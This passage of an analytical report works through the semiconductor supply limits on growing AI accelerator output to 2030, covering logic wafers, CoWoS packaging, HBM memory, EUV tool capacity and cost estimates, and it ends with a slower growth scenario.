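Logic wafer supply looks like a small problem until 2028, but the growth needed by 2030 looks impossible. Even if phones and PCs got no leading-edge wafers, total supply would have to grow 1.26x a year. If they kept the 3.4 million they had in 2025, fabs would have to make 15.6 million wafers in 2030. About 6 million of those would have to come from capacity added that year, nearly seven times what TSMC added in 2024. The real requirement is higher because the table leaves out networking chips and the ordinary processors in AI servers.

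**Packaging** runs into difficulty sooner. If CoWoS capacity reaches the expected 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, the year's average will be about 85,000, or 1.6x the 2025 average. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers were taking only 80–85% of CoWoS supply after the shortage eased, so using the rest could bring growth in 2026 close to 1.9x, provided packages don't get larger. That would leave no spare supply for later growth. By 2030, TSMC and its rivals would need about 21 plants the size of the one TSMC opened in 2023, each running at its full planned capacity of 83,000 wafers a month.

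**Memory.** The amount of HBM per die has stopped rising, at least for now. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB for its single die, and the B300 has 288 GB for two, or 144 GB each. Doubling the number of dies therefore takes at least twice as much HBM. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, with all three suppliers effectively sold out, so this requirement is already hard to meet in the first two years.

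By 2030 the case requires 34 million DRAM wafers, equal in area to about 29% of the silicon that chipmakers worldwide bought in 2025. The logic wafers would add another 10%. Memory makers plan for much less. If HBM output grew 1.6x a year from 2025, the rate SK Hynix projected for demand, it would supply only a third of the dies in 2030. At 1.45x a year, the rate one analyst firm projected for volume up to 2028, it would supply a fifth.

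These requirements also interact. An accelerator needs all its parts, so a new logic fab adds nothing to output if the memory arrives two years late. TSMC and the memory makers buy EUV machines from the same company, so a customer who pays for SK Hynix's machines may ease the memory shortage but make TSMC wait longer for its own.

The 12.2 million logic wafers and 34 million DRAM wafers are almost exactly what Patel's ceiling of 200 GW a year would require. On his assumptions, doubling dies until 2030 would therefore occupy all of the roughly 700 EUV machines he expects to exist by then, leaving none for phones, PCs or other memory. If each machine processed 150 wafers an hour instead of 75, half the machines would be enough.

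At 2025 prices, 32 times as many dies would cost $6.3 trillion a year, up from the roughly $196 billion that buyers spent on AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that all AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, and thinks that speeding up chip production from here would take "dramatic economic changes".

A slower version is much more plausible. If AI chips could take 80% of leading-edge wafers in 2030 and the supply of those wafers grew 1.15x a year, there would be enough for 16 times as many dies as in 2025, or growth of 1.7x a year. Including the jump of about 2.2x in 2025, dies would have grown 1.8x a year from 2024 to 2030. If HBM output grew only 1.6x a year, memory would limit that six-year average to about 1.7x, still in the upper half of Epoch AI's range.
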